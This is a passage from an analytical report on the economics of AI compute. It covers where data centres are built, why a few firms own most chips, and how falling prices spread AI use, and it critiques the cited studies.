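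The runs of 2026 don't show 20-fold growth either. Covenant-72B falls within the range that Epoch AI had already given for the largest runs of 2025. A few months are too short to show that the trend has ended, and a single well-funded project could bring growth back to the earlier rate. But a company with billions of dollars to spend on training would get more for its money by building a data centre.

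### Many sites, one owner

Methods for training a model across several sites are most useful to companies that already own many sites. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and Miller (2026) reports in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* that the company is looking for ways to train models on idle chips across its data centres. In one of the tests by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, Google quadrupled the number of learners for part of a run, as if it were borrowing machines that were idle at night. The run finished in 62 percent of the usual time, with no clear loss of quality. Because Google owned the machines, it didn't have to pay outsiders to lend them or check for faked results.

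In principle, medium-sized owners such as universities, national laboratories or smaller cloud companies could also train a model together without moving their chips, because most data centres can get connections of a few gigabits a second. They would still need enough chips between them, and an agreement about who pays and who controls the finished model.

If a single company spread its computing across many sites, this would mainly change the statistics on campus size. The largest of the 23 sites in the 10-gigawatt design would have less than 800 megawatts, while Colossus 2 already has 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment. A company that built that design could train a model with a hundred times the compute of Grok 4 without owning a campus as large as today's biggest.

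## Siting studies of why data centres go to a few regions

About three quarters of AI compute is in the United States, much of it in a few states, even though companies could build wherever power, land and labour are cheapest. Most chatbot users don't notice how far away the chips are, and a developer with enough fibre can train one model across several sites.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model that puts the same data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. The data centre has 100 megawatts of capacity, less than a tenth of Colossus 2's, and uses Nvidia GB200 chips. A hyperscaler pays for it out of its own profits.

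The model's inputs for each country are the costs of equipment, construction, electricity, staff and taxes, and the number of months before the first chips run. It assumes that the owner at first earns $10 per hour of chip time, keeps the chips busy 70 percent of the time and replaces them every four years. It adds up 12 years of income after costs and taxes, plus a final value of eight times average yearly earnings, and discounts future money at about 6 percent a year after inflation. By this calculation, the American site is worth roughly $10 billion.

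| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| It opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| It opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| The state gives no tax incentives | $338 million |
| Servers from Taiwan face a 20 percent tariff, and buyers bear 60 percent of it | $172 million |
| Gas turbines for on-site power cost twice as much | $168 million |
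| The climate is hot instead of cool like Finland's | $60 million |

Delay is expensive because a finished site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A year of those earnings is more than four times the loss in the table, because the owner of a late site mostly receives the money later rather than losing it. At a discount rate of 6 percent, receiving $10 billion one year late costs about $570 million, close to the model's result. The cost of delay therefore depends almost entirely on the site's value and the discount rate.

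The true cost of a delay could be higher. A developer that gets its chips running late also loses research time and perhaps customers, which simple discounting doesn't capture. If rental prices fall as more data centres open, the lost months would also have been the most profitable. But a company that learns of a delay early enough can send the chips to another site, in which case the region loses much more than the company does.

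Most other national differences matter little because servers and chips make up 70 to 80 percent of the construction cost and their prices are about the same everywhere. Land accounts for around 1 percent of the construction cost. Labour and construction are much cheaper in India than in the United States, but the model still ranks India lower because projects there take longer.

Electricity is a partial exception. The model starts from American prices, which are low, and British industrial prices are about three times as high. Losses in the model rise in proportion to the price, so paying British prices would cost the American site about $880 million, as much as opening 18 months late.

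### Time to power

"Time to power" is the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate it at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Their estimates for most of the other countries are between two and three years.

Each figure is the average of the times for two approaches. The company either waits for a grid connection or runs its own gas generators until the connection arrives. In the United States, waiting for the grid takes about 30 months and starting with generators takes about 18.

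These estimates involve a lot of judgement. Twenty American projects in Epoch AI's records took, or were due to take, an average of 25 months with grid power and 13 with on-site power. The researchers raised both figures because queues have grown and the records may favour unusually fast projects. They had fewer examples for other countries. The UAE's figure depends largely on one unfinished campus, Stargate UAE, so its two-month lead over the United States means little, though Germany's 18-month disadvantage is harder to dismiss.

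The main cause of delay is the grid. Developers wait up to seven years for a connection in Germany and Northern Virginia, and up to ten in the Netherlands. Large transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, now take more than two years to arrive in North America, up from one year before the pandemic. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. An American project must deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners, but some states move quickly, such as Texas, which took 11 days to approve the gas turbines at Stargate Abilene.

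Small changes in timing reorder the countries:

| Change in time to power | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| None | The UAE is first, the United States second, India fifth and Germany last |
| United States nine months faster | The United States moves up to first |
| United States a year slower | The United States falls to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India |
| India a year faster | India moves up to second |
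| UAE 18 months slower | The UAE falls to fourth |

The ranking changes easily because the leading countries' sites are close in value. The UAE site is worth only 3.5 percent more than the American one, and a year's delay reduces a site's value by 5.5 percent.

The ranking also assumes that a site earns the same revenue in every country, and this matters more than any of the costs. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent. The researchers found that Google and Amazon charged 23 percent more in South Korea than in the other countries for an older generation of chips. If the effect is proportional, that would add nearly 40 percent to the value of a Korean site and probably put South Korea first. Those prices are for inference only and could fall as companies build more there. Still, the ranking reflects where a data centre is cheap and quick to build more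 than where it would earn the most.

Differences of a few percent could leave one country with most of the world's AI compute, probably because chips are scarce. A company with a limited supply sends each batch to the site that can switch it on first, so a country that is only slightly faster can receive most of the chips.

### Moving the computation to the power

Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, ask what would happen if companies built new data centres where power is plentiful and sent the work there by fibre. Their model covers 149 countries and more than 4,000 regions, with data on power lines, gas pipelines, fibre, water and land prices. It places the data centres that the world is due to add by 2030 so as to minimise this sum:

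yearly cost of all sites + penalty × capacity still waiting for power

The study covers 36 combinations of data centre growth and climate policy. If companies stay near today's hubs and expand the local power supply, 10 to 15 percent of the world's data centre capacity is still waiting for a connection in 2030. Moving the work elsewhere brings more than 95 percent of that delayed capacity online. With slow growth, 45 percent of the capacity that moves comes from the United States. Canada receives 47 percent because of its hydropower, cold weather and cheap land, and Norway receives 18 percent. With fast growth, Canada's share drops to 29 percent as its best sites fill up.

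The headline saving is 44 to 47 percent of construction costs, which exclude servers and chips. In the slow-growth case, the cost falls from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt of computing equipment. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of $26 a watt for servers and chips raises these figures to $43.70 and $35.60, so the saving on a complete data centre is about 19 percent.

The saving also depends on comparing relocation with an expensive alternative, a data centre near an existing hub that generates all its own power and is built on land at local prices. Qu and colleagues' self-powered sites cost $8 a watt more than the relocated ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures suggest that gas turbines add only about $2 a watt, since doubling the turbines' cost lowers the value of a 100-megawatt site by $168 million. A company that can run turbines for a year or two until it gets a grid connection would therefore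 save much less by moving.

The model excludes regions where capital would cost more than the project is likely to earn, including parts of North Africa, southern Latin America and Eastern Europe. The capital can come from local borrowing or from international investors who charge extra for a country's risk. The model sets no limit on how much data the fibre can carry, on the grounds that only about half the capacity of undersea cables is in use. A few routes, such as a cable ring in the Caribbean, could still fill up.

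The study leaves out almost all politics, including energy security, data security and compensation for places that take on other countries' pollution. The researchers acknowledge that their plan depends on governments removing barriers to cross-border data flows. Under the plan, carbon emissions from new data centres fall by 38 percent overall, but moving capacity from Europe to North Africa raises them.

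Companies have done something similar within the United States by building in Texas instead of Northern Virginia or California. Moving abroad is less attractive. Canada and Finland have cheap power and cool climates, but the financial model ranks both below the United States, where projects are faster. Qu and colleagues' equations leave out the time needed for permits and construction at the new sites, so they don't account for slower projects abroad.

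The model also has a single planner who minimises total cost. In reality, a company that gives up its place in Virginia's queue for power leaves that power to a competitor.

### What existing clusters offer

Cloud companies were already building in a few places before the AI boom. *Where the Cloud Rests* (Pan Fang and Greenstein, 2025) examines where American data centres opened in 2018 and 2019. Independent operators favoured cities, where they could be close to their customers. The large cloud providers built mostly in a small number of places, often sparsely populated ones, and the paper found little sign that they would spread much further.

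*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift worldwide, from sites scattered near users to clusters with good power, fibre and government support. It projects that fewer than ten regions will account for nearly two thirds of the electricity that six large companies' data centres use in 2030. Its evidence on the companies' motives is weaker, because it comes from using language models to analyse corporate reports, policy documents and news coverage, and a company may prefer to write about renewable energy rather than tax breaks.

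An established cluster of data centres has fibre routes, customers who want fast links to one another, and experienced builders and suppliers. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) reviews earlier work on siting and finds that fibre connections rank nearly as high as power, especially for work that needs quick responses.

For a large AI campus, though, new fibre is cheap. Qu and colleagues estimate that it adds about $0.18 a watt even in poorly connected regions, or $18 million for a 100-megawatt site. In the financial model, a 12-day delay would cost about the same. Fibre and customers therefore help to explain why Northern Virginia has around 13 percent of the world's data centre capacity, but they explain the new campuses in Texas less well.

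Clusters can also use up the resources that attracted companies to them. Frankfurt has so many cloud data centres that its grid has little capacity left for AI.

A cluster of data centres could keep growing if it led utilities to build more power plants nearby. Ma looks for this effect in 3,005 American counties from 2010 to 2024. Ma predicts each county's data centre floor area and new generating capacity from its income, economic output, population density and other lasting characteristics, and finds that the parts left unpredicted rise and fall together. When floor area is 2.7 times as large, a county adds about 3 megawatts more generating capacity that year, or 2 megawatts once Ma limits the influence of extreme cases.

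Ma goes further and argues that the data centres cause the new capacity. The main evidence is a jump in new capacity three years after a county's first data centre opens, about as long as a power plant takes to build and connect. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that year runs from −282 to 3,522 megawatts, so the data are compatible with no effect. The central estimate of 1,620 megawatts is also implausibly large, given that the average county added 9 megawatts a year and the most any county added in a single year was 3,185.

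Another doubt comes from a test in which Ma gave counties random opening dates 500 times. The average effect should have been near zero, but it was 3.3, slightly more than the main estimate of 3.0. Ma considers the test a success because he compares the 3.3 with a different estimate, 508. If all these numbers are in the same units, random dates produce about as large an effect as the real dates do.

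Companies may also choose counties where a utility already plans a new plant. Ma tries to rule this out by using the previous year's data-centre floor area, but utilities announce plants several years ahead. The study finds a clear positive link in the West, a negative one in the Northeast and no clear link elsewhere. Power crosses county lines, so a north-eastern data centre may depend on a plant that this method doesn't connect with it. The study is decent evidence that data centres and power plants often arrive in the same western counties, but it doesn't show which attracts the other.

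### How close inference has to be

Network delay limits how far a data centre can be from its users. Qu and colleagues allow 100 milliseconds for a request and its reply, including 5 milliseconds of processing. Light in fibre needs 0.01 milliseconds per kilometre for the round trip, and cables run about 20 percent longer than the straight line between two places. The greatest distance is therefore

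(100 − 5) / (0.01 × 1.2) ≈ 7,900 kilometres

The same formula gives the range for stricter limits:

| Longest acceptable delay | Range | What a data centre in Dallas could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 7,900 km | North America and parts of western Europe |
| 50 milliseconds | 3,750 km | The whole mainland United States south of Canada |
| 20 milliseconds | 1,250 km | Denver and Atlanta |
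| 10 milliseconds | 420 km | Houston and Austin |

Cutting the limit from 100 to 50 milliseconds raises the share of delayed capacity that the model can't place by only about 3 percent. The researchers assume that 5 percent of computing, such as controlling robots, has to stay near its users.

Network delay matters little for a chatbot, but more for a program that has to contact a distant model many times in a row. A hundred round trips of 50 milliseconds add five seconds. The operator can often avoid this by running the whole task inside the data centre, so that only the request and the final result cross the network.

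Inference may still move closer to some users. In *what really drives data center location decisions*, Pan Fang told Pett that cloud companies can use independent data centres when they need a site near customers. Pett expects that some work may move closer to users while other work gathers in large rural hubs, and that laws on where data must stay could send some investment abroad. For chatbots, these laws seem a stronger reason than network delay to build data centres in many countries.

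### Local opposition and the limits of the grid

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly in the United States. In the first three months of 2026 it blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures cited in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). If the $130 billion includes chips, it would pay for about 3.4 gigawatts of capacity. Some of these projects are only delayed, so the lasting loss is probably smaller.

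By 13 November, voters had also decided 47 local measures on data centres in 2026, and 46 of them limited development, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Four more were due in December. Two of these, in Clarksville, Arkansas, concerned up to $55 billion in bonds for one project, not whether the company could build it. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters in ten states backed restrictions in November, and that their concerns included electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction.

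Concern about data centres' effects on electricity prices and outages has some basis. *Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) compared areas near AI data centres with similar areas elsewhere, before and after developers released large models. Wholesale electricity prices rose by up to 25 percent in the worst-affected part of PJM, a grid in the eastern United States, and areas near the data centres had 0.5 to 1 more outages per year. The size of these effects is uncertain because a release date is only a rough guide to when and where a model runs. The researchers had verified training details for only four models.

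Local opposition can make data centres more concentrated. A company that loses a vote in one county may go to another, but if many places refuse, the remaining projects will crowd into the few that still accept them. National restrictions would have a different effect, since a year's extra delay is enough in the financial model to put the United States behind Canada, Finland and India.

On-site generation can also either spread data centres out or concentrate them, because it lets a company build where the grid is weak but also lets a crowded cluster keep growing. About 30 percent of planned American data centres are expected to use it, according to an industry analysis that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. Gas generators suit sites of a few hundred megawatts better than sites of several gigawatts, which should favour smaller campuses. They also need fuel, and GE Vernova, one of the largest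 makers of turbines, has sold out through 2028.

Data centres would face less pressure to move if they used the grid more flexibly. According to the International Energy Agency, the United States and the European Union could connect about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if data centres cut their demand during the busiest 1 percent of the time. Operators could use batteries in those hours or send work to other regions.

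### War risk in the Gulf

The financial model that puts the UAE in the lead doesn't account for the war with Iran. In March 2026, Iran's state news agency said the country's military had targeted an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, and Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE. The fighting disrupted Emirati ports that handle building materials. A large campus is easy to find and hard to defend against cheap drones, which gives companies a reason to divide their chips among several sites.

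Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two war scenarios in June 2026. In a short war, projects open six months late, construction other than computing equipment costs 10 percent more, and insurance costs 0.5 percent of the investment each year. The UAE site is then worth 1.7 percent less than the American one. In a long war, the delay is a year and both extra costs double. The UAE falls to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind the United States.

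Both scenarios may understate the cost of insurance. The price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to 5 percent of the amount insured. Epoch AI estimates that a 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion. Insuring all of it at that rate for 12 years would cost about $1.6 billion in today's money, or 16 percent of the site's value. Premiums may fall, and an owner could insure only part of the site.

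In both war scenarios, the United States ranks first. War in the Gulf could therefore make AI compute more geographically concentrated, even if companies respond by building smaller campuses.

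## Economic models of why a few firms own the machines

Power and permits help to explain where companies build data centres, but not why five companies own most of the chips inside them. Economists usually start with fixed costs, which a firm pays once however much it sells. As Zeytoon-Nejad notes in *AI and the Economy* (2026), AI systems cost a lot to develop and little to copy. If F is the cost of training a model, q the amount of work it does for customers and c the running cost per unit of work, then

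average cost = F/q + c

Suppose training costs $500 million and running the model costs $2 per million tokens. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens pays $7 per million, of which $5 is for training. A rival that sells ten times as many pays $2.50, so it can undercut the first developer and still make a profit. But another tenfold increase only lowers the cost to $2.05. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) reports that Google's models were already processing about 980 trillion tokens a month by mid-2025. A fixed cost of $500 million would keep out small developers, but it's too small to explain why there are so few large ones.

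### How many developers a market can hold

The standard model of entry assumes that firms sell identical products, that each decides how much to produce given what the others produce, and that customers spend a fixed total, S, whatever the price. With N firms, each takes in S/N. Competition leaves each firm with a fraction 1/N of that revenue after running costs, or S/N². New firms enter until this sum only just covers the fixed cost F, which gives

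N = √(S/F)

Ford and Stern (2011) start from this formula in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*. If the market size S is 100 and the fixed cost F is 1, the market holds ten firms. Each takes in 10 and keeps a tenth of it, just enough to pay the fixed cost. If F rises to 4, the market holds only five firms. If S then also quadruples, to 400, the number returns to ten. The number of firms rises only if the market grows faster than the fixed cost.

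*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites an estimate by J.P. Morgan analysts that the AI industry needs revenue of $650 billion a year to justify the infrastructure it plans to build by 2030. The consultancy Bain puts the figure at $2 trillion. As a rough guide, a market of $650 billion would support five developers with fixed costs of $26 billion a year each, but only three if each paid $50 billion. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, though some of that runs finished models and so isn't a fixed cost.

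### When firms choose their own fixed costs

In the formula, technology sets F, as it sets the price of the smallest workable factory. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, called such costs exogenous. But in many industries, firms choose how much to spend on advertising or research, and spending more than their rivals wins them customers. Sutton called these costs endogenous. They are also sunk, meaning that a firm can't get the money back if it leaves the industry.

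A larger market makes winning customers more valuable, so firms spend more to win them, and this spending uses up revenue that would have supported new entrants. Sutton (2007, first published in 1991) tested this idea in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Larger markets could support many more companies where companies advertised little, but where they advertised heavily, as in breakfast cereals, a few companies led even in the United States, the largest of the six countries.

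Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, works through a simple version. The price is fixed, and firm i, which spends Aᵢ on advertising, gets this share of the customers:

share of firm i = Aᵢʳ / (A₁ʳ + A₂ʳ + … + A_Nʳ)

The number r measures how strongly customers respond to spending. If r is 1 or less, the number of firms rises without limit as the market grows, but if r is above 1, the number of firms never exceeds r/(r − 1), however large the market becomes. The equations also apply if firms spend the money on compute to improve their models.

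| r | Customers of a firm that spends twice as much as a rival | Most firms the market can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the rival's | No limit |
| 1.25 | 2.4 times | 5 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 3 |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 |

For AI, r could be above 1 even though each doubling of compute improves a model's predictions by less than the last, because customers compare models with one another. A programmer choosing between a model that finishes a job and a slightly cheaper one that fails near the end will usually choose the first, even if the two differ little on a technical measure. Nobody has measured r for AI models, so the table shows what the number of developers depends on but doesn't predict that number.

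The same model helps explain why cheaper computing has led to larger clusters. Suppose r is 1.25 and five developers share a market that leaves $100 billion a year after running costs. In equilibrium, each spends $20 billion on compute, and this amount doesn't depend on the price of chips. If chips become half as expensive, each developer still spends $20 billion and gets a cluster with twice as many chips. A developer that saved the money and kept its cluster the same size would have half its rivals' compute, and its share of customers would fall from 20 percent to less than 10.

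By contrast, a shop that used an early personal computer for its accounts didn't lose customers when another shop's accounts ran faster, so it could spend less on a computer as prices fell.

In this model, cheaper chips alone would leave each developer's spending flat. Spending rises when the market grows or investors expect it to grow. Litowitz and colleagues argue that falling prices have enlarged the market by making AI worthwhile for jobs such as processing documents in bulk. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, add that software developers redesign their products when tokens get cheaper. A program that once sent an AI model one question may now have it plan, use tools and check its work, which takes many times as many tokens. If the price per token halves and use triples, total spending rises by half.

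Concentration of this kind isn't necessarily bad for customers. In Ford and Stern's numerical example, the number of firms rises with the market until there are about three, when they begin to compete on quality. If the market then grows tenfold, their equations imply that the number of firms falls to 2.7 and the price rises by about 10 percent, but quality triples because each firm's fixed spending rises about fourteenfold. Ford and Stern measure only quality for the price, not any harm from depending on so few suppliers.

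### Serving many users at once

Large firms also have advantages in running models. To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it can use the same reading for many users at once. Take a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each on a server with eight H100s. The chips can together read about 27 trillion bytes a second, so one pass through the model takes 15 milliseconds. If the server costs $20 an hour and has a single user, a million tokens cost about $83. With 100 users, each pass yields 100 tokens and the cost falls to 83 cents. The savings continue until there are about 300 users, when calculation becomes the bottleneck instead of memory. (This ignores the memory that each conversation needs for itself.)

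Many recent models need more users than that, because each token passes through only a few of the model's experts and the rest sit idle unless other users' tokens pass through them. When DeepSeek published its V3 model, it said it generated text on groups of at least 320 chips. That is far more than a household or small business could keep busy.

DeepSeek reported that on one day in February 2025, when its chatbot was among the most popular in the world, its whole service ran on about 1,800 chips on average and 2,200 at the peak. That is tiny compared with a hyperscaler's stock, and the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. If a company with a few thousand chips can get most of the savings from serving users together, those savings explain why people don't run the best models at home, but they would still allow hundreds of owners.

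The need to keep chips busy favours larger firms up to a greater size. If a company needs 100 chips on an average day but 160 on a busy one, a hundred such companies would need 16,000 chips if each had its own, but only about 10,600 if they shared them and their busy days were unrelated. Customers tend to be busy at the same hours, which reduces the saving. A company that does its own research can use the spare chips in quiet hours, as DeepSeek did by moving chips to research and training at night.

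Large clusters also have disadvantages. In a training cluster of 3,000 chips, hardware fails about every ten hours, according to figures that Litowitz and colleagues cite, and recovering from failures adds about 30 percent to the training time. A larger cluster fails more often unless its owner finds ways to contain the faults.

### Cheap money and early orders

Large owners can borrow at lower interest rates. In May 2025, CoreWeave agreed to pay 9.25 percent interest on five-year bonds, while Meta paid a little over 4 percent on five-year bonds that autumn. A one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion. If a company borrowed the whole sum and repaid the equipment loan over five years and the building loan over fifteen, CoreWeave's rate would add around $1.3 billion a year compared with Meta's, or about 15 percent of the site's yearly cost. That is a serious handicap, but a faster or better-run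 company could overcome it.

The biggest owners can also pay for much of their construction without borrowing, although less of it than before. In US Senate banking committee testimony, West (2026) cited a Morgan Stanley projection that large technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, J.P. Morgan thought hyperscalers' cash and high-grade bonds could probably cover the industry's needs for 2026. But the bank expected the yearly need to exceed $1.4 trillion by 2030, more than those sources could supply. Lenders who have to choose will probably favour borrowers with other profitable businesses, at least at first.

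A good credit rating also helps a company get into the queue for chips and power. By October 2025, Nvidia had about $500 billion of orders for its two latest generations of chips through the end of 2026. A supplier that builds a factory or a power station for one customer needs to believe the customer will still be there to pay. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island, which the owner would have to restart. The same promise from a new company would have been worth much less.

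Companies that order too late have to pay whatever the remaining suppliers ask. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Ordering early is an advantage only while supply is scarce. If chips and power become plentiful, companies that signed long-term contracts at peak prices will be stuck paying more than the market rate.

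### Landlords who invest in their tenants

Cloud companies own shares in some of the developers that rent from them. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

A cloud company can afford to pay more for shares in an AI developer than an ordinary investor can. Suppose it invests $10 billion, the developer spends $8 billion of that on renting its chips, and 30 percent of the rent is profit. The cloud company gets $2.4 billion back, so the shares cost it a net $7.6 billion. An ordinary investor would pay the full $10 billion for the same stake. The cloud company also gains a large customer that keeps its chips busy.

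The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud owners can bear short-term losses on AI because they will benefit in the long run from developers' growing need for compute. But cloud owners' investments in AI have also allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to compete with Google and Meta, which have their own chips. These investments probably make chip ownership more concentrated and model development less concentrated.

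Ramzanali points out that sellers have long lent money to their customers, but that buying shares in them on this scale seems new. Because the companies own parts of one another, trouble at one could spread quickly to the rest.

### Whether a lead feeds on itself

A developer with more customers has more money for its next model and more records of how people use the current one. If the money and the records both improve the next model, a small lead could grow until only one developer is left.

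In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a 2024 paper on the market for large AI models, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found fierce competition among the leading developers but thought that economies of scale could make the market more concentrated. There are also economies of scope, because one general model can do work that would otherwise need many specialised ones. They were concerned that the market could "tip" towards a single leader whose advantages reinforce one another. They were also concerned about vertical integration, in which one company works at several stages of production. For example, a cloud owner that also develops models could give its own models the best terms for compute.

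Model developers have similar conflicts with the companies that build products on their models. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant model builders. All three also compete with start-ups that pay to use their models.

Zhang and Zhang turn the feedback from user data into a formal model. Its main assumptions are as follows:

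- Customers choose among four developers by capability, price and personal taste. At equal prices, a model that is 10 percent more capable than a rival attracts about 27 percent more customers.
- A developer collects data in proportion to use, and old data lose value at a steady rate. If D is its stock of data and Q its use, the stock changes by ηQ − μD a year.
- Compute and data together produce capability, and neither can fully replace the other. Doubling both raises output by more than double.
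- A developer's model loses value faster the further it falls behind the leader's.

According to the paper, the four developers can coexist when the ratio of η to μ is below a threshold, but a higher ratio leads to a monopoly. In a simulation, one developer raises its research investment by half and takes nearly the whole market within five years.

The threshold doesn't survive a check of the algebra. The condition for instability is

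(ηQ/μD) × customers' sensitivity × productivity of data > penalty for falling behind

When the stock of data is steady, ηQ equals μD, so the first term is 1 and the ratio that was supposed to decide the outcome drops out of the formula. With the paper's own values, the product of the other two terms is about 1.6, while the penalty is 0.6. By this formula, the market moves toward monopoly even in the baseline case, which the paper describes as stable. The paper is also inconsistent about the penalty, which keeps developers level in the formula but pushes weaker developers further behind elsewhere.

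The simulated takeover also depends on the three rivals continuing to invest at their old rate while they lose their customers. Real developers respond by raising money, copying methods or cutting prices. The model is still useful as a list of what a runaway lead would require, but it gives no reason to think one is near.

The data feedback seems weak so far. ChatGPT has had far more users than any other chatbot since 2022, yet Anthropic and Google have kept up with OpenAI. Developers also get much of their new training data by having models attempt tasks that a program scores, which requires compute but no users. The feedback from revenue looks stronger. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune, and the company has been spending heavily on compute.

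### Rivals, rental firms and tenants

These theories have to explain three facts that don't fit a simple story of ever-increasing scale. There are several frontier developers, firms that rent out chips have grown quickly, and two of the leading developers own hardly any chips.

Sutton's theory is consistent with several developers, since an r of 1.25 allows five. But this is a weak test, because some value of r would fit almost any small number. The models also describe firms that cover their costs, while some developers still depend on investors to fund their losses, so there may be more developers now than the market can support. Export controls and national policy partly separate Chinese developers from American ones, so the world may have room for more developers than a single market would.

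The growth of rental firms is harder to explain if size and cheap borrowing decide everything. CoreWeave's revenue rose from about $230 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024 and $5.1 billion in 2025. One reason is that it rents out time on chips, which is a different product from what a developer sells. An hour on one company's H100s is much like an hour on another's, so an owner gains little by spending more on quality than its rivals. The square-root formula therefore fits chip owners better than Sutton's theory does, and the number of owners should rise as the market grows.

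Their independence is limited, though. Microsoft supplied 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Nvidia, which owns shares in CoreWeave, agreed in 2025 to buy up to $6.3 billion of any computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others. Nvidia has good reason to support new buyers, since Google and Amazon design chips that compete with its own. The entry models leave out suppliers like Nvidia, which may prefer many customers to a few powerful ones.

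Renting also lets developers compete without owning chips. Polo describes the theory of contestable markets, in which the threat of entry keeps prices low even if only one firm is active. This works if a newcomer can leave without losing its investment. Suppose a newcomer buys a $5 billion cluster that lasts five years and leaves after one. If it sells the cluster for its full remaining value of $4 billion, it has paid $1 billion. If it recovers only half of that value, it has paid $3 billion. A developer that rents for a year avoids this risk, although it still can't recover what it spent on research and training.

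The deregulation of American airlines in the late 1970s tested the theory. Airlines could move aircraft to other routes or sell them, so economists expected new competitors to enter easily. But the established airlines kept the best take-off and landing slots at busy airports and used them to hold off competitors. Long-term reservations of chips and power could protect established AI firms in the same way.

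### Reasons to expect less concentration

Returns to scale could weaken. If customers stopped noticing the difference between the best model and one trained with half the compute, r would fall below 1, and the market could support more and more developers as it grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gap between large and small developers' models eventually shrinks, which supports this possibility. Open-weight models would add to the pressure against concentration.

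Developers whose models are nearly identical have to compete on price, which leaves them less money to cover their fixed costs. In most of the economic models that Polo reviews, tougher price competition leaves fewer firms in a market of a given size. Some developers would probably fail or merge before the market grew enough to support others.

Specialised chips could lower the cost of running models and weaken Nvidia's position, but their effect on ownership depends on who can buy them. Suppose a company spends $500 million designing a chip, and each one it uses saves $10,000 compared with buying from Nvidia. The company has to use 50,000 of them to recover the design cost, which is far easier for Google or Amazon than for a small cloud company. Chip designers that sell to everyone, such as the American company Cerebras, would spread the benefit more widely.

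Of the advantages described so far, cheap borrowing and early orders are the most likely to fade, because they depend on how much capital, power and equipment the industry needs at once. Competition in quality could last as long as customers care which model is best.

### What a bust would do

A collapse in AI investment would make machines cheaper, but perhaps only companies that still had money would benefit. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a bust, as happened with railways, unless regulators act first.

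Ramzanali's account of a bust suggests how this might happen. Investors who no longer expect good returns demand higher interest or refuse to lend. Hyperscalers halt construction, starting mainly with sites they don't own. Rental firms that depend on the hyperscalers then go out of business. By Ramzanali's figures, roughly half to two thirds of the internet companies founded around the dot-com boom had disappeared by mid-2003. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have income from other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on AI. The cloud companies that already own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic would be obvious buyers for them.

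The entry formula allows for the opposite result. Suppose a bust halves what customers spend on AI but lets a newcomer buy a $38 billion site for $11.4 billion, or 30 percent of its original cost. If all fixed costs fell by the same proportion, the market could support 29 percent more firms. Newcomers would have to get the cheap equipment quickly, because chips lose value within a few years, but banks lend least in a crisis, so Wheeler's outcome seems more likely in the first years after a bust. Ramzanali proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud, which would make the government an owner instead of leaving the sites to the largest companies.

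The hyperscalers have also borrowed heavily, and in Ramzanali's worse scenario, losses reach banks, insurers and pension funds, as they did in 2008. If losses spread that far, even the richest companies might be unable to buy much. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit in the long term, so a bust might reduce America's share of the world's compute even if it left fewer companies owning American compute.

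## Price and usage data on how far AI spreads

Five companies own most AI chips, but about a billion people use AI, and the price of an answer of a given quality keeps falling. This wide use and the falling prices are the strongest evidence against the idea that AI simply reverses the history of the personal computer.

### The price of a fixed score

The lowest cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research. The researchers chose five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For a range of scores on each test, they identified the model that could reach each score at the lowest cost at different times over three years. They measured cost per question, which accounts for models that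 have a low price per token but write very long answers.

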